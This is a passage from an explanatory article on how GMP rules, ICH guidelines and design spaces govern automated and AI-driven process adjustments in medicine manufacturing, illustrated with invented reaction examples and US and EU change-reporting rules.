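# Automated process adjustment within approved operating ranges: when AI may recommend or execute changes in medicine manufacturing

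## How a medicine's manufacturing process is approved and controlled

Automated process adjustment is the use of software to change the settings of a manufacturing process, such as temperature or feed rate, during production. The law limits this practice in medicine manufacturing because a regulator approves a medicine together with a description of how the company makes it, and the company may need permission to depart from that description. Since the mid-2000s, regulators have also been willing to approve a range of operating conditions in advance, called a design space, within which the manufacturer can change settings without a new filing. An AI model can suggest such a change to an operator or make the change itself. Both uses have to fit into a system of approval, inspection and record-keeping that regulators built around people following written instructions.

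### Approval and inspection

A company that wants to sell a medicine files an application with a regulator. The application contains clinical evidence and a technical description of the manufacturing process, which covers the ingredients, the sequence of steps, the settings for each step and the tests along the way. The regulator assesses this description and approves it together with the medicine.

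Inspectors separately check the factory against good manufacturing practice (GMP), the legally backed rules on how companies must make, check and document medicines. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes Q7, the international GMP guide for active ingredients. It is advisory, but it gives a fair picture of what inspectors look for: written procedures, calibrated instruments, validated computer systems, and a quality unit independent of production. The quality unit approves the master production instructions and any change that could affect quality, and it releases or rejects each batch of active ingredient. The company should not delegate these responsibilities to anyone else.

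Companies organise this work through a pharmaceutical quality system, which they use to control changes, deviations, records and release. The usual model is Q10, a guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and industry from Europe, Japan, the United States and elsewhere agree common technical standards. *Pharmaceutical Quality System* (2008), the text of Q10, describes four elements: monitoring of process and product, correction and prevention of failures, change management, and management review. Whatever in Q10 goes beyond regional GMP rules is optional, but companies have an incentive to adopt it. ICH said that later changes might be handled more easily for companies that can show both an effective quality system and a good understanding of their process.

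Regulators can therefore scrutinize an AI system that adjusts a process both when they review the application and when they inspect the factory. FDA's discussion paper *Artificial Intelligence in Drug Manufacturing* (2023) acknowledged that applicants may need clarity about which uses of AI fall under the agency's oversight. These uses vary widely, from scheduling deliveries to setting a reactor's temperature.

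### One process, from recipe to release

Suppose a company makes an active ingredient by heating a dissolved starting material in a stirred tank at 60°C for four hours. The main reaction turns the starting material into the drug. A much slower side reaction turns a little of the drug into an impurity, which must stay below 0.2%. Heat speeds up both reactions, but it speeds up the side reaction more.

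The figures are invented but can be worked through with simple chemistry. Suppose that at 60°C the main reaction has a rate constant of 1.5 per hour and the side reaction 0.00045 per hour, with activation energies (which set how sharply a rate rises with temperature) of 60 and 120 kilojoules per mole. After four hours, about 0.25% of the starting material is left and the impurity is at an acceptable 0.15%. If the tank runs at 65°C for the same four hours, the impurity doubles to 0.30% and the batch fails. Stopping early only partly offsets the higher temperature. At 65°C the reaction uses up the same share of starting material in 2.9 hours, but the impurity still reaches 0.21%.

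Regulators call the impurity level a critical quality attribute, a measurable property of the product that must stay within limits to protect the patient. They call temperature and time critical process parameters, which are settings whose variation affects a critical quality attribute. Both terms come from the ICH guideline Q8, which the European Medicines Agency (EMA) publishes as *ICH guideline Q8 (R2) on pharmaceutical development* (2017).

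According to EMA's *Points to consider for ICH Q8/Q9/Q10 guidelines* (2012), a quality attribute is critical mainly because of how severely a failure would harm a patient, which engineering cannot change. The criticality of a process parameter instead depends on how likely a harmful variation is and how readily the company would detect it, so better control can lower it. In the example, a more reliable cooling jacket makes temperature less critical but does not make the impurity less toxic.

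The control strategy is the planned set of controls, from raw materials to final tests, that keeps product quality within limits. Here it might consist of a purity specification for the starting material, a permitted temperature range, a sample from the tank before cooling, and a laboratory test of the finished ingredient. The company proposes these controls in its application, and the regulator agrees to them.

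Factory staff carry out the strategy using paper or electronic documents. The master production instructions list the steps in order, the process parameter ranges, the sampling plan and any time limits. Each batch has its own record, in which staff enter the actual values of the critical parameters, the test results and any deviation from the instructions. Under Q7, the record also includes the signatures of the people who performed each critical step and of those who supervised or checked it. Signing is less straightforward when a program, rather than an operator, adjusts a valve, because it is less obvious who performed the step.

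The release decision comes last. Before a batch of active ingredient leaves the company's control, the quality unit reviews the records of the critical steps and any investigation of a deviation. For finished medicines, a named professional called the Qualified Person makes the release decision in the European Union, and the head of the quality unit makes it in the United States. Some companies have permission to use measurements from the process in place of the final laboratory test, a practice known as real time release testing. The Q8 text that EMA publishes states that the batch must still undergo GMP review.

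### Adjustment before machine learning

GMP has never required a reaction to follow a completely fixed recipe, such as 60°C for four hours. Under Q7, production staff can adjust a process based on an in-process test without first asking the quality unit, provided they stay within limits the quality unit has already approved. FDA also does not expect time limits where the operator is working towards a target value, such as drying a powder to a set moisture content.

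Even a fixed recipe relies on some automation. To hold the tank at 60°C, a controller compares the thermometer reading with the setpoint, the target value for the parameter, and opens or closes a steam valve according to the difference, or error. This is called feedback control. The standard industrial version responds to both the present error and the error accumulated over time, so it also corrects small but persistent shortfalls. Feedback control needs no detailed knowledge of the chemistry, but it can act only after an error occurs, and it corrects only what the instrument measures. Thermometers, pH probes and flow meters do not measure quality attributes, so the controller in this example can hold the tank at exactly 60°C while the impurity increases. The National Academies' *Innovations in Pharmaceutical Manufacturing on the Horizon* (2021) singled out this limitation of the instruments.

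Feedforward control corrects for a disturbance before it affects the product. Suppose a delivery of starting material contains an acid residue that doubles the rate of the side reaction. The fixed recipe then gives 0.30% impurity, even though the temperature stays at its setpoint. If the company measures the residue on arrival, it can run that batch at 50°C for 7.8 hours, which uses up the same share of starting material and brings the impurity back to about 0.15%. The accuracy of the correction depends on the assumed link between residue and reaction rate, and feedforward alone cannot detect an error in that link, so engineers usually combine it with feedback.

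Predictive control uses a process model, a mathematical model that predicts how the process or its product will behave. At each step, perhaps every minute, the controller takes the latest measurements and uses the model to predict the results of many possible sequences of heating and cooling over the next hour or so. It scores each sequence, typically by adding up the squared gaps between predicted and desired values plus a penalty for large or abrupt adjustments, and discards any sequence that would break a limit. It then carries out only the first adjustment of the best sequence, measures again and repeats the calculation, so that fresh measurements can correct the model's errors before they build up.

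For the heated reaction, the model could be the two rate equations behind the figures above. The controller would also need an estimate of the impurity level while the batch is running. A spectrometer in the tank can sometimes provide this. If not, engineers can build a soft sensor, which is a model that uses several measurable quantities to infer one that can't be measured directly.

On a continuous production line, these methods are arranged in three layers. The first uses local feedback loops to control each machine. The second keeps the quality attributes on target, sometimes by adjusting several machines at once, and the third coordinates the plant. An AI model could work in any of these layers. A model that adjusts a powder feeder directly controls less of the process than one that resets the targets for the whole line.

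### What machine learning adds

Predictive control needs a usable model, and for many processes nobody can write down the equations. Two rate constants describe the heated tank tolerably well, but a bioreactor full of living cells is harder to model because the cells' waste products affect their growth and their growth affects the waste. Machine learning can produce a process model from production and sensor data instead of from first principles. Engineers often combine the two approaches in a hybrid model, where known chemistry supplies the main equations and a learned component models what those equations leave out. Learned models can also serve as soft sensors or replace a detailed simulation that is too slow to run during production.

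In 2021, the National Academies found few direct uses of machine learning in pharmaceutical manufacturing. In 2023, FDA wrote that several manufacturers had reported control systems that combine knowledge of the process with AI techniques.

The main difficulty with learned models is getting enough suitable data. A model is dependable only if its training data include the variables that matter and cover the conditions in which it will be used, and some medicines are produced only three to five times a year. A neural network with tens of thousands of adjustable parameters can fit so few batches almost perfectly and still predict the next one badly. It can also be hard to explain why the network made a particular prediction. This is inconvenient during process development and more serious when the manufacturer must explain a change, such as a temperature increase, to an inspector.

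A static model's parameters stay fixed while it is in use, whereas an adaptive model keeps learning from new data. The National Academies described machine learning methods as designed to change when new data arrive, but a company can also train a network, freeze it, and later replace it with a retrained version. Companies have traditionally handled manufacturing models this way. They develop and validate a model, put it to use, and update it through the change control process of the pharmaceutical quality system. A continuously learning model fits this process badly because the version in use may not be the one the company validated.

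### Why regulators wanted adjustable processes

Regulators became interested in process adjustment because of a weakness in fixed recipes, not because of AI. As the acid residue illustrates, if the settings never respond to the raw material, variation in the material passes into the product. FDA's *PAT* (2004), its guidance on process analytical technology, observed that most pharmaceutical processes still ended after a set time, as in "blend for 10 minutes." Ten minutes may suit one delivery of powder but not the next, even if both meet the official specification, because such specifications generally cover chemical identity and purity but not physical properties such as particle size.

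FDA conceded that the perception of a rigid regulatory system was one reason often given for the industry's reluctance to innovate. That perception arose because companies treated many procedures as frozen and handled many process changes through regulatory filings. In response, FDA encouraged timely measurement of materials and processes during production, and control based on those measurements. A step would end when the material reached the desired state, within a range of acceptable times, rather than after a fixed time. FDA also saw room to handle changes to well-understood processes less restrictively, in some cases without a filing. The scheme was voluntary, and FDA still lists the guidance as final.

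Q8 turned this line of thinking into an international guideline. ICH adopted it in November 2005 and three years later added an annex comparing two styles of development. In the minimal style, the manufacturing process is fixed, and tests during the process are used mainly to decide whether a batch continues or stops. In the enhanced style, the process is adjustable, with feedforward and feedback controls where appropriate. The annex also introduced the "adaptive process step", which responds to its input materials so that a company can accept more variation in what it buys. "Adaptive" here means that the process adjusts, which is possible even with a static model, though later readers could take it to mean that a model learns.

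Adoption was slower than the guidelines' supporters might have hoped. Spectroscopic instruments cost more than thermometers, are less rugged, and need specialists to calibrate them. The National Academies also found a widespread belief in the industry that any advanced sensor was meant to replace final testing, so companies applied the strictest validation standards even to sensors that only helped control the process. Q8 also allowed companies to keep their fixed recipes. A company that wanted an adjustable process had to show the regulator how far the settings could move, and in what combinations, before quality suffered.

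## The design space: which operating ranges are approved in advance

A company that wants an adjustable process proposes a design space in its application. Once the regulator approves it, operating anywhere inside it does not count as a change to the process, but moving outside it does. A design space remains optional, as ICH confirmed in October 2024 in revised answers that EMA published as *ICH Q8, Q9 and Q10 Questions and answers (R5)* (2025).

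### The definition

The Q8 text that EMA publishes defines a design space as the "multidimensional combination and interaction of input variables" (such as the properties of raw materials) and process parameters "that have been demonstrated to provide assurance of quality".

The words "combination and interaction" mean that the approval covers settings together. A list of separate ranges is not enough, because the safe range for one setting may depend on the value of another. "Input variables" means that the region can include materials as well as machine settings. The company that received starting material with an acid residue could add the residue level as a third axis, alongside temperature and time, and propose lower temperatures for deliveries with more residue. "Demonstrated" means that the company has the burden of proof.

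Q8 does not define "assurance" numerically, so it does not specify whether a batch made at the edge of the region should have a 90% or a 99.9% chance of passing its tests. Statisticians have argued about this since the guideline appeared.

### Two acceptable ranges that fail together

Consider a second invented process, simpler than the heated tank. A company heats a reaction mixture at a temperature T between 60 and 70°C for a time t between 4 and 8 hours. Its experiments fit this formula:

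impurity (%) = 0.10 + 0.008 × (T − 60) × (t − 4)

The last term is zero whenever the temperature is 60°C or the reaction time is four hours. At 70°C for eight hours, the impurity reaches 0.42%, which exceeds the 0.30% limit, so the batch fails.

Rearranging the formula shows that the allowed region is where (T − 60)(t − 4) is no more than 25. At 70°C the reaction can run for at most 6.5 hours, and an eight-hour reaction can be no hotter than 66.25°C. On a chart of temperature against time, the region is a rectangle with an inward curve replacing the corner where temperature and time are both highest.

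Engineers who changed one setting at a time could miss this. Starting from 60°C and four hours, they would see no extra impurity when they lengthened the reaction, and none when they returned to four hours and raised the temperature. They might reasonably conclude that neither setting affected the impurity level.

### Setpoints, normal ranges and alarm limits

Factories use several other kinds of range, which are easy to confuse with a design space. The table shows how they might look if the company normally ran this process at 64°C for six hours.

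| Term | What it describes | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Setpoint | The value the controller tries to hold | 64°C |
| Normal operating range | Ordinary variation around the target | 63–65°C |
| Proven acceptable range | How far one parameter can move while the others stay put | 60–70°C, at 6 hours |
| Design space | Combinations that the company has shown to be acceptable | (T − 60)(t − 4) ≤ 25 |
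| Region studied | Everything the experiments covered, failures included | 60–70°C with 4–8 hours |
| Equipment alarm limit | The value at which the control system warns or shuts down | Warning at 66°C, heater cut-off at 90°C |

The normal operating range gives the least freedom. According to EMA's *Questions and answers* (2017), this range describes variation that the company cannot always control, not deliberate adaptation of the process. A company therefore could not rely on it to justify software that deliberately changed the temperature, even by one degree.

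A proven acceptable range permits deliberate changes to only one parameter at a time, with the others at their targets or within their normal ranges. In the example, the whole temperature range is acceptable at six hours, since even 70°C gives only 0.26% impurity. The whole time range is acceptable at 64°C, where eight hours gives 0.23%. But if both parameters vary across their full ranges, impurity can reach 0.42%, which is why ICH does not accept a set of proven acceptable ranges as a design space.

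EMA and the industry disagree about how to handle parameters that a company knows interact. EMA wants them in a design space. Otherwise the company may claim a proven acceptable range for only one of them and must keep the rest close to target. Two European trade associations, EFPIA and EBE (2017), objected that this made the design space, which is optional, compulsory in practice. They added that it would penalize companies for learning more, since a company that had varied its parameters one at a time and never found the interaction could register several ranges.

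The associations have a point about incentives, but the example also shows why EMA would worry. A company could raise its target temperature from 64 to 70°C, which is acceptable at six hours, and later lengthen the reaction to eight hours because its file lists 4–8 hours as acceptable. Each step changes only one parameter, but the second produces a failing batch. EFPIA and EBE themselves asked EMA to clarify its expectations for successive changes like these.

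Alarm limits are part of the control system and may have little to do with quality. Engineers might set the heater cut-off to protect the vessel, far above any temperature the product could tolerate. Even an alarm meant to protect the product can miss a bad combination if it checks each parameter separately. A batch held at 68°C for eight hours stays within both of the ranges studied, but its predicted impurity is 0.36%.

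Companies normally study a larger region than the design space, though the two can be the same if every experiment succeeds. Q8 describes it as helpful, but not essential, to find the edge of failure, the point beyond which the product no longer meets its limits. The boundary of a design space may therefore be where the product starts to fail, or only where the company stopped experimenting.

### How a company builds the region

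*Integrated Process Modeling* (Zahel, Hauer and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual order of work. Process experts first list the parameters that might affect quality. The company then runs experiments on the most likely ones, fits a statistical model to the results, and compares the model's predictions with the quality limits.

The first step is a risk assessment, in which experts can rank each parameter by how probable, severe and detectable its effects would be, to keep the number of experiments manageable. ICH does not expect a company to study the interactions of every parameter, but the company has to justify which ones it chose and describe those it considered. The boundary may hold only while the parameters left out stay where they were during the experiments. For example, if the company never varied the stirring speed, its results do not support a region in which that speed can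 change freely.

The experiments then vary several parameters together in a planned pattern, which statisticians call a design of experiments. The simplest plan for the example has four runs, one at each corner of the temperature–time rectangle. Apart from random variation, three runs give 0.10% impurity and the fourth gives 0.42%, which exposes the interaction that one-at-a-time testing missed. Repeat runs at the centre would show how much batches differ when the settings stay the same. EMA's *Quality by design* says the agency would expect companies to verify the key experiments by repetition and under GMP conditions.

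The third step is to turn the results into a process model, such as the regression formula above. In advice published by EMA, an ICH working group generally classes design space models as medium impact, because they help assure quality but are not the only indicator of it. For such a model, an applicant might supply the assumptions, the equations, and a comparison of predictions with measurements.

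Machine learning can also define a design space. In *QbD-Based Design Space Development for Honey-Containing Traditional Chinese Medicine Tablets*, researchers trained several models and used the best one to predict a tablet's disintegration time, hardness and tendency to crumble. They then searched a four-dimensional grid of candidate formulations and kept those that met all the criteria. A model used this way sets the boundary during development and doesn't need to be connected to a production line.

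In a process with many steps, it is also often unclear how much impurity an early step can leave behind, because the limits apply to the final product and later steps remove some of the impurity. Zahel and colleagues dealt with this for a growth hormone by linking models of three purification columns, using the predicted output of each column as the input to the next.

In *Integrated Process Model Applications Linking Bioprocess Development to Quality by Design Milestones* (2021), Taylor, Marschall and colleagues used a similar chain of models for an antibody. They fixed one parameter at each of ten points across its range, let the others vary around their setpoints, and ran 1,000 simulations per point to estimate how often the final product would fail. The proven acceptable range ended where the failure rate passed a chosen cut-off. Q8 likewise permits a single design space to span several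 steps. Such a design space is harder to develop but can give the company more freedom.

### Ranges, equations and feedback rules

A company can describe the same knowledge to the regulator in different forms. The easiest to use is a set of independent ranges, which forms a rectangle inside the true region on a two-parameter chart. In the example, the company could file 60–70°C with 4–6.5 hours, or 60–66.25°C with 4–8 hours. Either rectangle covers 62.5% of the region studied, whereas the full curved region covers about 92%. Q8 makes a similar comparison for a tablet granulation step and acknowledges that an applicant may prefer the smaller rectangle because it is simpler to operate.

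The company can instead file the inequality itself, (T − 60)(t − 4) ≤ 25. This keeps the whole region, but staff can no longer check temperature and time against separate limits in the instructions. According to the ICH advice that EMA published, when a company calculates a process parameter or quality attribute from a formula, the batch record would include the inputs and the result.

A design space can also change during a batch. Q8 gives the example of a drying step whose permitted temperature or pressure follows a path over time. Above the path, too much impurity can form, and below it the particles can wear away.

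The ICH advice also mentions feedback controls that adjust parameters during processing. In the example, the rule might be to keep heating until a spectrometer in the tank reads 0.25% impurity or the main reaction is complete, whichever comes first. The company would then rely less on the formula and more on the spectrometer, so it would have to show that the readings are accurate across the whole region.

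Whichever form the company chooses, the design space only defines where the process may operate, and the control strategy is meant to keep the process within those limits.

### From the laboratory to the production vessel

Companies typically develop design spaces with small equipment because experiments in a full-size vessel are expensive, but the results may not hold at production scale. A large tank heats less evenly than a flask, so material near the hot wall may form extra impurity. Q8 accepts development at any scale, provided the company justifies why the results are relevant to production. If the design space is to cover several scales, the company should define it using quantities that do not depend on equipment size. For a mixture that stirring can damage, the company could specify the shear rate (a measure of how strongly the liquid is sheared) instead of the stirrer speed.

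Checking the region in production equipment is called design space verification. EMA and FDA's *Questions and Answers on Design Space Verification* (2013) does not require companies to repeat the original experiments at commercial scale, verify whole areas of the region, or find the edge of failure. The agencies observed that initial verification often takes place only at or near the target conditions, and warned that a later move into an unverified area may carry higher or unknown risks. Process validation is a separate exercise that shows the commercial process performs consistently. ICH sees no need to run validation batches at the region's outer limits if the company explored the region sufficiently during development.

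A check near the target can reveal little, as the example shows. If uneven heating in the production tank raised the coefficient in the formula from 0.008 to 0.010, the impurity at 64°C and six hours would rise from 0.16% to 0.18%, which a company could easily mistake for ordinary variation. At 70°C and 6.5 hours, a point on the approved boundary, it would rise from 0.30% to 0.35%.

The agencies spread verification of the design space over the life of the product, with extra monitoring when the company moves to a new area within it. European regulators expect a verification protocol in the application if the company has not yet verified that area at commercial scale, while FDA expects the plan to be available at the factory. Neither asks for further steps if the company has shown that its design space does not depend on scale.

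### How much assurance at the edge?

The formula predicts a single impurity value for each combination of settings, but real batches scatter around that value because materials, equipment and measurements vary, and because the company estimated the coefficients from a limited number of experiments. If the combined error follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.03 percentage points, a batch on the boundary, where the predicted impurity is exactly 0.30%, has a 50% chance of exceeding the limit.

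John Peterson, a statistician at GlaxoSmithKline, made this criticism in Pharma Manufacturing's *What Your ICH Q8 Design Space Needs* (2010). Standard methods for analysing designed experiments mostly concern the average result at each setting. If a company draws its design space around the settings with acceptable averages, the space will be too large, because it will include settings where the next batch is unlikely to meet every specification. One of Q8's own illustrations builds a design space this way, overlaying contour plots of two tablet properties, and shows no allowance for prediction error.

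*Statistical Considerations in Design Space Development (Part III of III)*, by Stan Altan and five industry co-authors (Pharmaceutical Technology, 2010), gives a worked example. The regression line for a degradation product reached the 1.00% limit when a process factor, scaled from −1 to 1, was at 0.49. Three of the six observations at about that setting were over the limit. Allowing for uncertainty lowered the upper end of the acceptable range from 0.49 to −0.08, which reduced the range by more than a third.

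The problem gets worse with several quality attributes. Where the average-based boundaries of two attributes cross, each attribute has a 50% chance of passing. If their errors are independent, the batch has a 25% chance of passing both tests.

Peterson's remedy was to define the region by the probability of success. Write x for a combination of settings and α for the chosen level of reliability. The design space is then:

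{ x : P(all attributes within limits | x) ≥ α }

The design space is every combination of settings at which a batch has a probability of at least α of meeting all its limits at once. For the invented process with α at 95%, the prediction must be at least 1.645 standard deviations below the limit, which is at most 0.30 − 1.645 × 0.03, or about 0.25%. This means (T − 60)(t − 4) can be at most about 18.8.

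| Chance of passing on the boundary | Largest (T − 60)(t − 4) | Longest time at 70°C | Share of region studied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 6.5 hours | 92% |
| 95% | 18.8 | 5.9 hours | 83% |
| 99% | 16.3 | 5.6 hours | 77% |

Requiring the extra assurance removes fairly little of the region here because the impurity is well below its limit over most of it. The loss can be much greater. Peterson described an early-stage chemical process with four quality measures and four adjustable factors, including temperature and reaction time. Even the best settings gave only about a 60% to 70% chance of meeting all four specifications, so a region requiring a 95% chance would have been empty. Further analysis indicated that a larger experiment, together with a 30% cut in process variation, would bring the better settings to 95% or more.

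For models more complicated than one formula with one error term, companies usually estimate the probability by simulation. At each combination of settings, a computer draws plausible values for the model's uncertain coefficients, adds random batch-to-batch variation, and predicts the quality attributes. It repeats this thousands of times and calculates the share of simulated batches that pass. The coefficient values can come from Bayesian statistics, which combines the experimental data with earlier knowledge, or from bootstrapping, which generates many artificial data sets and refits the model to each. Peterson considered the bootstrap easier to follow but warned that simple versions make the region slightly too large.

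There is no agreed value for α. *Bayesian Approach to Probabilistic Design Space Characterization* (Kusumo, Gomoescu and colleagues, 2020) treats the choice as a trade-off specific to each process, because a low value lets in settings that will fail and a high value shuts out settings that would have worked. Published choices vary. *Optimization of membrane dispersion ethanol precipitation process* required at least a 90% chance of meeting the criteria. The test formulations in *QbD Approach for Development of a Mucoadhesive Thermosensitive Gel for Oral Application* had a 5% probability of failure, and *Development of a Robust Control Strategy for Fixed-Dose Combination Bilayer Tablets* set the acceptable limit at 1%.

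### Costs and replies

Defenders of regions based on averages can reply that companies don't have to operate at the edge. Altan and colleagues suggest keeping the normal operating range away from the boundary, with a buffer that reflects variation in raw materials, drift in the controls, measurement error and uncertainty in the model. The company can also rely on the rest of its control strategy, including the final laboratory test. And if the product is never close to its limit, as with a degradation product that never exceeds 0.3% against a limit of 1.0%, accounting for uncertainty barely moves the boundary.

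These replies are reasonable for a process that stays near its target. They work less well as a defence of the boundary, because the approval covers the whole region and there is a buffer only if the company builds one. A program that searches for the cheapest or fastest permitted settings may well end up at the edge unless someone has programmed it to leave a margin.

The probability-based method excludes good settings along with bad ones. In *Determination and validation of design space for mesenchymal stem cell cultivation processes*, allowing for uncertainty in predicted cell growth reduced the number of conditions wrongly included but increased the number wrongly left out. More data can narrow the uncertainty, but each additional batch costs money.

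The stated probability is also reliable only if the model is accurate. If the production tank's true coefficient is 0.010, a batch on the supposed 95% boundary has about a 65% chance of passing. Kusumo and colleagues acknowledge that a large error in the model's structure can make the probabilities misleading, and they suggest comparing several candidate models as one remedy. A real company would also have to estimate the prediction error, assumed here to be 0.03, perhaps from only a few batches. A tolerance interval accounts for the uncertainty in that estimate by setting bounds that should contain a given share of future batches with a given level of confidence. With fewer batches, the bounds are wider and the design space is smaller.

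Computing power also limits how a design space can be found. In *A Method for Finding a Design Space as Linear Combinations*, Oberleitner, Zahel and Herwig (2023) note that testing ten values of each of ten parameters requires ten billion combinations. They consider grid methods practical for at most six or seven parameters, fewer than many biological processes have. They instead use an optimizer to search directly for the largest set of independent ranges whose tolerance intervals stay within the limits. Kusumo and colleagues start with points scattered across the region studied and repeatedly replace the least reliable with more reliable ones, which concentrates the calculation where it is most useful.

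Better algorithms may not be enough to make design spaces widely used. EFPIA and EBE reported that regulatory and statistical expectations had discouraged some of their member companies from seeking one. Drawing on experience rather than a survey, Oberleitner and colleagues write that manufacturers often leave the results of large development projects out of the control strategy and return to controlling each parameter separately.

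## Moving inside a design space and changing it: what must be reported

Under the glossary of Q8, which EMA publishes, operating inside an approved design space is not a change, but moving outside it "would normally initiate a regulatory post approval change process". An ICH working group therefore advised, in a document EMA published in 2012, that movement within the approved space does not require a regulatory filing.

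ICH applies the same rule to formulations. A company can adjust its formulation within the design space to suit the properties of its materials without submitting anything, according to *Is the minimal approach accepted by regulators?* (2016), which reproduces some of ICH's answers to common questions.

Q8 treats changing a design space differently from moving inside it, leaving expansion, reduction and redefinition to regional requirements. A company that shrinks its design space after finding a weak spot therefore has a change to report, even though it will have less freedom to adjust the process.

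Accidentally leaving the design space is a deviation, which a company must record, assess and close before it releases the batch. Suppose the company with the invented heating process has registered the stricter of its possible boundaries, where (T − 60)(t − 4) can be at most 18.8. A fault delays cooling, and one batch spends 6.5 hours at 68°C, which gives a value of 20. The batch has about a 91% chance of passing its impurity test, but it is still a deviation because it was made outside the approved region. The company has no change to file because it has not changed its process. If it wanted to run every batch for 6.5 hours at 68°C, it would first have to extend the design space.

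### What stays in the quality system

Movement inside the design space remains subject to GMP. The ICH working group expects each company's quality system to capture these movements and the data gained from them, but lets the company decide how. Under FDA's *ICH Q12* (2021), a draft guidance on managing changes after approval, companies likewise manage and document the lowest-risk changes internally, and FDA may verify them during an inspection. A regulator may therefore learn of a move months later, from records at the factory.

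An engineer who changes a setpoint twice a year can easily document each move, but a controller that adjusts the temperature every minute makes 360 adjustments in a six-hour batch, too many for a quality unit to review as separate changes. The sensible arrangement is for the quality unit to approve the controller and its limits beforehand and for the software to log every adjustment. ICH has not prescribed this, but it fits Q7's provision for adjustments within pre-approved limits.

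### Established conditions

Whether a change needs a submission depends on which parts of the company's application are binding. An application can run to thousands of pages, and much of it is background. ICH Q12, a guideline on managing a medicine's manufacture after approval, introduced the term "established conditions" for the legally binding information necessary to assure product quality. A company must make a submission to change an established condition, but not to change anything else.

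Q12 also bases the type of submission on the risk of the change. High-risk changes need prior approval, moderate- and low-risk changes need notification, and companies manage the lowest-risk changes only within their quality system.

An example in the annexes of EMA's *ICH guideline Q12 on technical and regulatory considerations* shows how the grading can work for a powder-blending step. The table gives part of the example, with the category that would apply to a change in each item. The last column shows what ICH calls a performance-based approach, in which the company controls the step mainly by measuring its output.

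| Item | Fixed settings | Design space | Control by measured output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing principle (diffusion) | Prior approval | Prior approval | Prior approval |
| Equipment type (V-blender) | Moderate notification | Low notification | Not reported |
| Blend speed | 20 rpm: moderate notification | 10–20 rpm: moderate notification | 15 rpm: not reported |
| Blend time | 20 minutes: moderate notification | 15–25 minutes: moderate notification | 20 minutes: not reported |

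With fixed settings, slowing the blender from 20 to 18 rpm requires a notification. With a design space, the same change requires no report, and the company must submit a notification only if it changes the ranges themselves. In the last column, the company does not have to report any change of speed or time, although ICH still labels both parameters critical. Whether a company must report a change therefore depends not only on whether the parameter is critical but also on what else in the control strategy would catch a bad result.

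In the United States, a company can propose a list of established conditions, either in the original application or later. The list can cover the whole manufacturing section or, as FDA has told companies, as little as one unit operation. If the company proposes nothing, FDA applies the list it would normally infer from its regulations and guidance. A company that proposes only three of a step's five parameters has to justify leaving out the other two with its risk assessment and supporting evidence. A company can also argue for a lower reporting category than FDA's guidance recommends if it understands the process well enough to show that the risk is lower.

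### US and European reporting categories

The US rules are in Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, section 314.70 for most drugs and section 601.12 for biological products. The European rules are in the Variations Regulation, where a "variation" is a change to an approved medicine. Both systems have roughly the same levels as Q12.

| Q12 category | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
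| Prior approval | Prior approval supplement: the company waits for FDA's approval | Type II: the company waits for the regulator's approval |
| Moderate notification | Changes being effected in 30 days (CBE-30): the company waits 30 days after FDA receives the supplement | Type IB: the company notifies first and waits 30 days |
| Low notification | Changes being effected (CBE-0), with no waiting period, or an entry in the annual report | Type IA: the company makes the change, then notifies immediately or within 12 months |
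| Not reported | Quality system only | Quality system only |

A company must notify FDA of each change beyond the range allowed in the approved application, except minor editorial changes, as Van Buskirk, Asotra and colleagues explained in *Best Practices for the Development, Scale-up, and Post-approval Change Control* (2014). The reporting category depends on the change's potential to harm the product's identity, strength, quality, purity or potency. The company must assess the effects itself before distributing any product made with the change. If the change raises doubts about safety, the company needs prior approval, whatever category the guidance suggests.

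Van Buskirk and colleagues, some of whom worked at FDA, described US practice in 2014 as requiring a prior approval supplement, the most demanding reporting category, for a change to an active ingredient's manufacturing process unless an approved design space covered it. With that coverage, the same change could fall outside the reporting categories altogether.

Under the European rules, a company can make a Type IA change at its own risk before the regulator has reviewed it, but must stop if the regulator rejects it. For a Type IB variation, the company can go ahead if the regulator has not replied within 30 days of the start of the procedure. Type IB is also the default for any change that the rules do not list. If the regulator thinks that such a change may significantly affect quality, safety or efficacy, it can ask the company to resubmit it as Type II.

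### How Europe classifies a change to the design space

The current European list is in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the details of the various categories of variation* (2025), which has applied since 15 January 2026. It has separate entries for active ingredients and finished products, but the classification is the same in both:

| Change | Category |
|---|---|
| New design space for one or more manufacturing steps | Type II |
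| Change to, or extension of, an approved design space | Type IB |
| New design space for an analytical procedure | Type IB |

For all of these, the company submits the results of its development studies, including risk assessment and experiments that varied several factors together where appropriate. It describes the region in a table, an equation or both, with the limits of each variable. The entry for active ingredients also lists process modelling as a possible source of evidence.

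As the first two rows show, a company has to wait for approval of its first design space but can later extend it by notifying the regulator and waiting 30 days. The lighter requirement is understandable because the regulator has already assessed the model and the experiments once. Still, an extension takes the process to settings that the regulator has never accepted, and the list does not distinguish a one-degree extension from one that doubles the region. A company planning a large extension would be wise to discuss it with the regulator first.

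### Where Europe accepts Q12 only in part

A company that sells the same medicine in several regions wants to agree on one list of binding conditions and reporting categories with all the regulators. Q12 was meant to make this possible. According to ISPE's *ICH Q12 Transformational Product Life Cycle Management*, an account from an industry engineering society, the draft drew more than 600 consolidated comments, and the ICH group acknowledged that some regions might struggle to implement every provision promptly.

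The European Union was one such region. EMA's *Note on EU implementation of ICH Q12* (2020) explained that the term "established conditions" did not exist in European law, although it broadly matched the information that companies could already change only by filing a variation. The agency considered two parts of Q12 incompatible with EU law at the time: the additional risk-based ways of choosing established conditions and their reporting categories, and the product lifecycle management document, which lists them.

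The revised Variations Regulation has applied since 1 January 2025, according to *Guidance on the application of the revised variations framework*, a notice from HMA, the network of national medicines agencies. The regulation now recognises the lifecycle document, and companies can add one through a Type II variation. However, the document has limited force under EMA's *Questions and answers on the use of Product Lifecycle Management (PLCM) document* (2026). It is optional, and companies cannot yet include it in a first application. Above all, the Commission's list determines the category of each future change, regardless of what is in the lifecycle document. The list includes entries for making changes "in line with" an approved lifecycle document, but EMA has told companies not to use them until it issues further guidance.

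A company can therefore persuade FDA that it understands a parameter well enough to report changes to it in an annual report, and still have to file a Type IB variation for the same change in Europe. EMA now explains that it takes "established conditions" to include material attributes, quality attributes and process parameters with their limits and ranges, but not development and validation data. For the heated mixture, the inequality that defines the region would be binding, but not the experiments behind it.

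The US position is not completely settled either. FDA adopted Q12 in May 2021, but in April 2026 it still listed its guidance on implementing Q12 as a draft.

### A lasting new setpoint, and a move into untried territory

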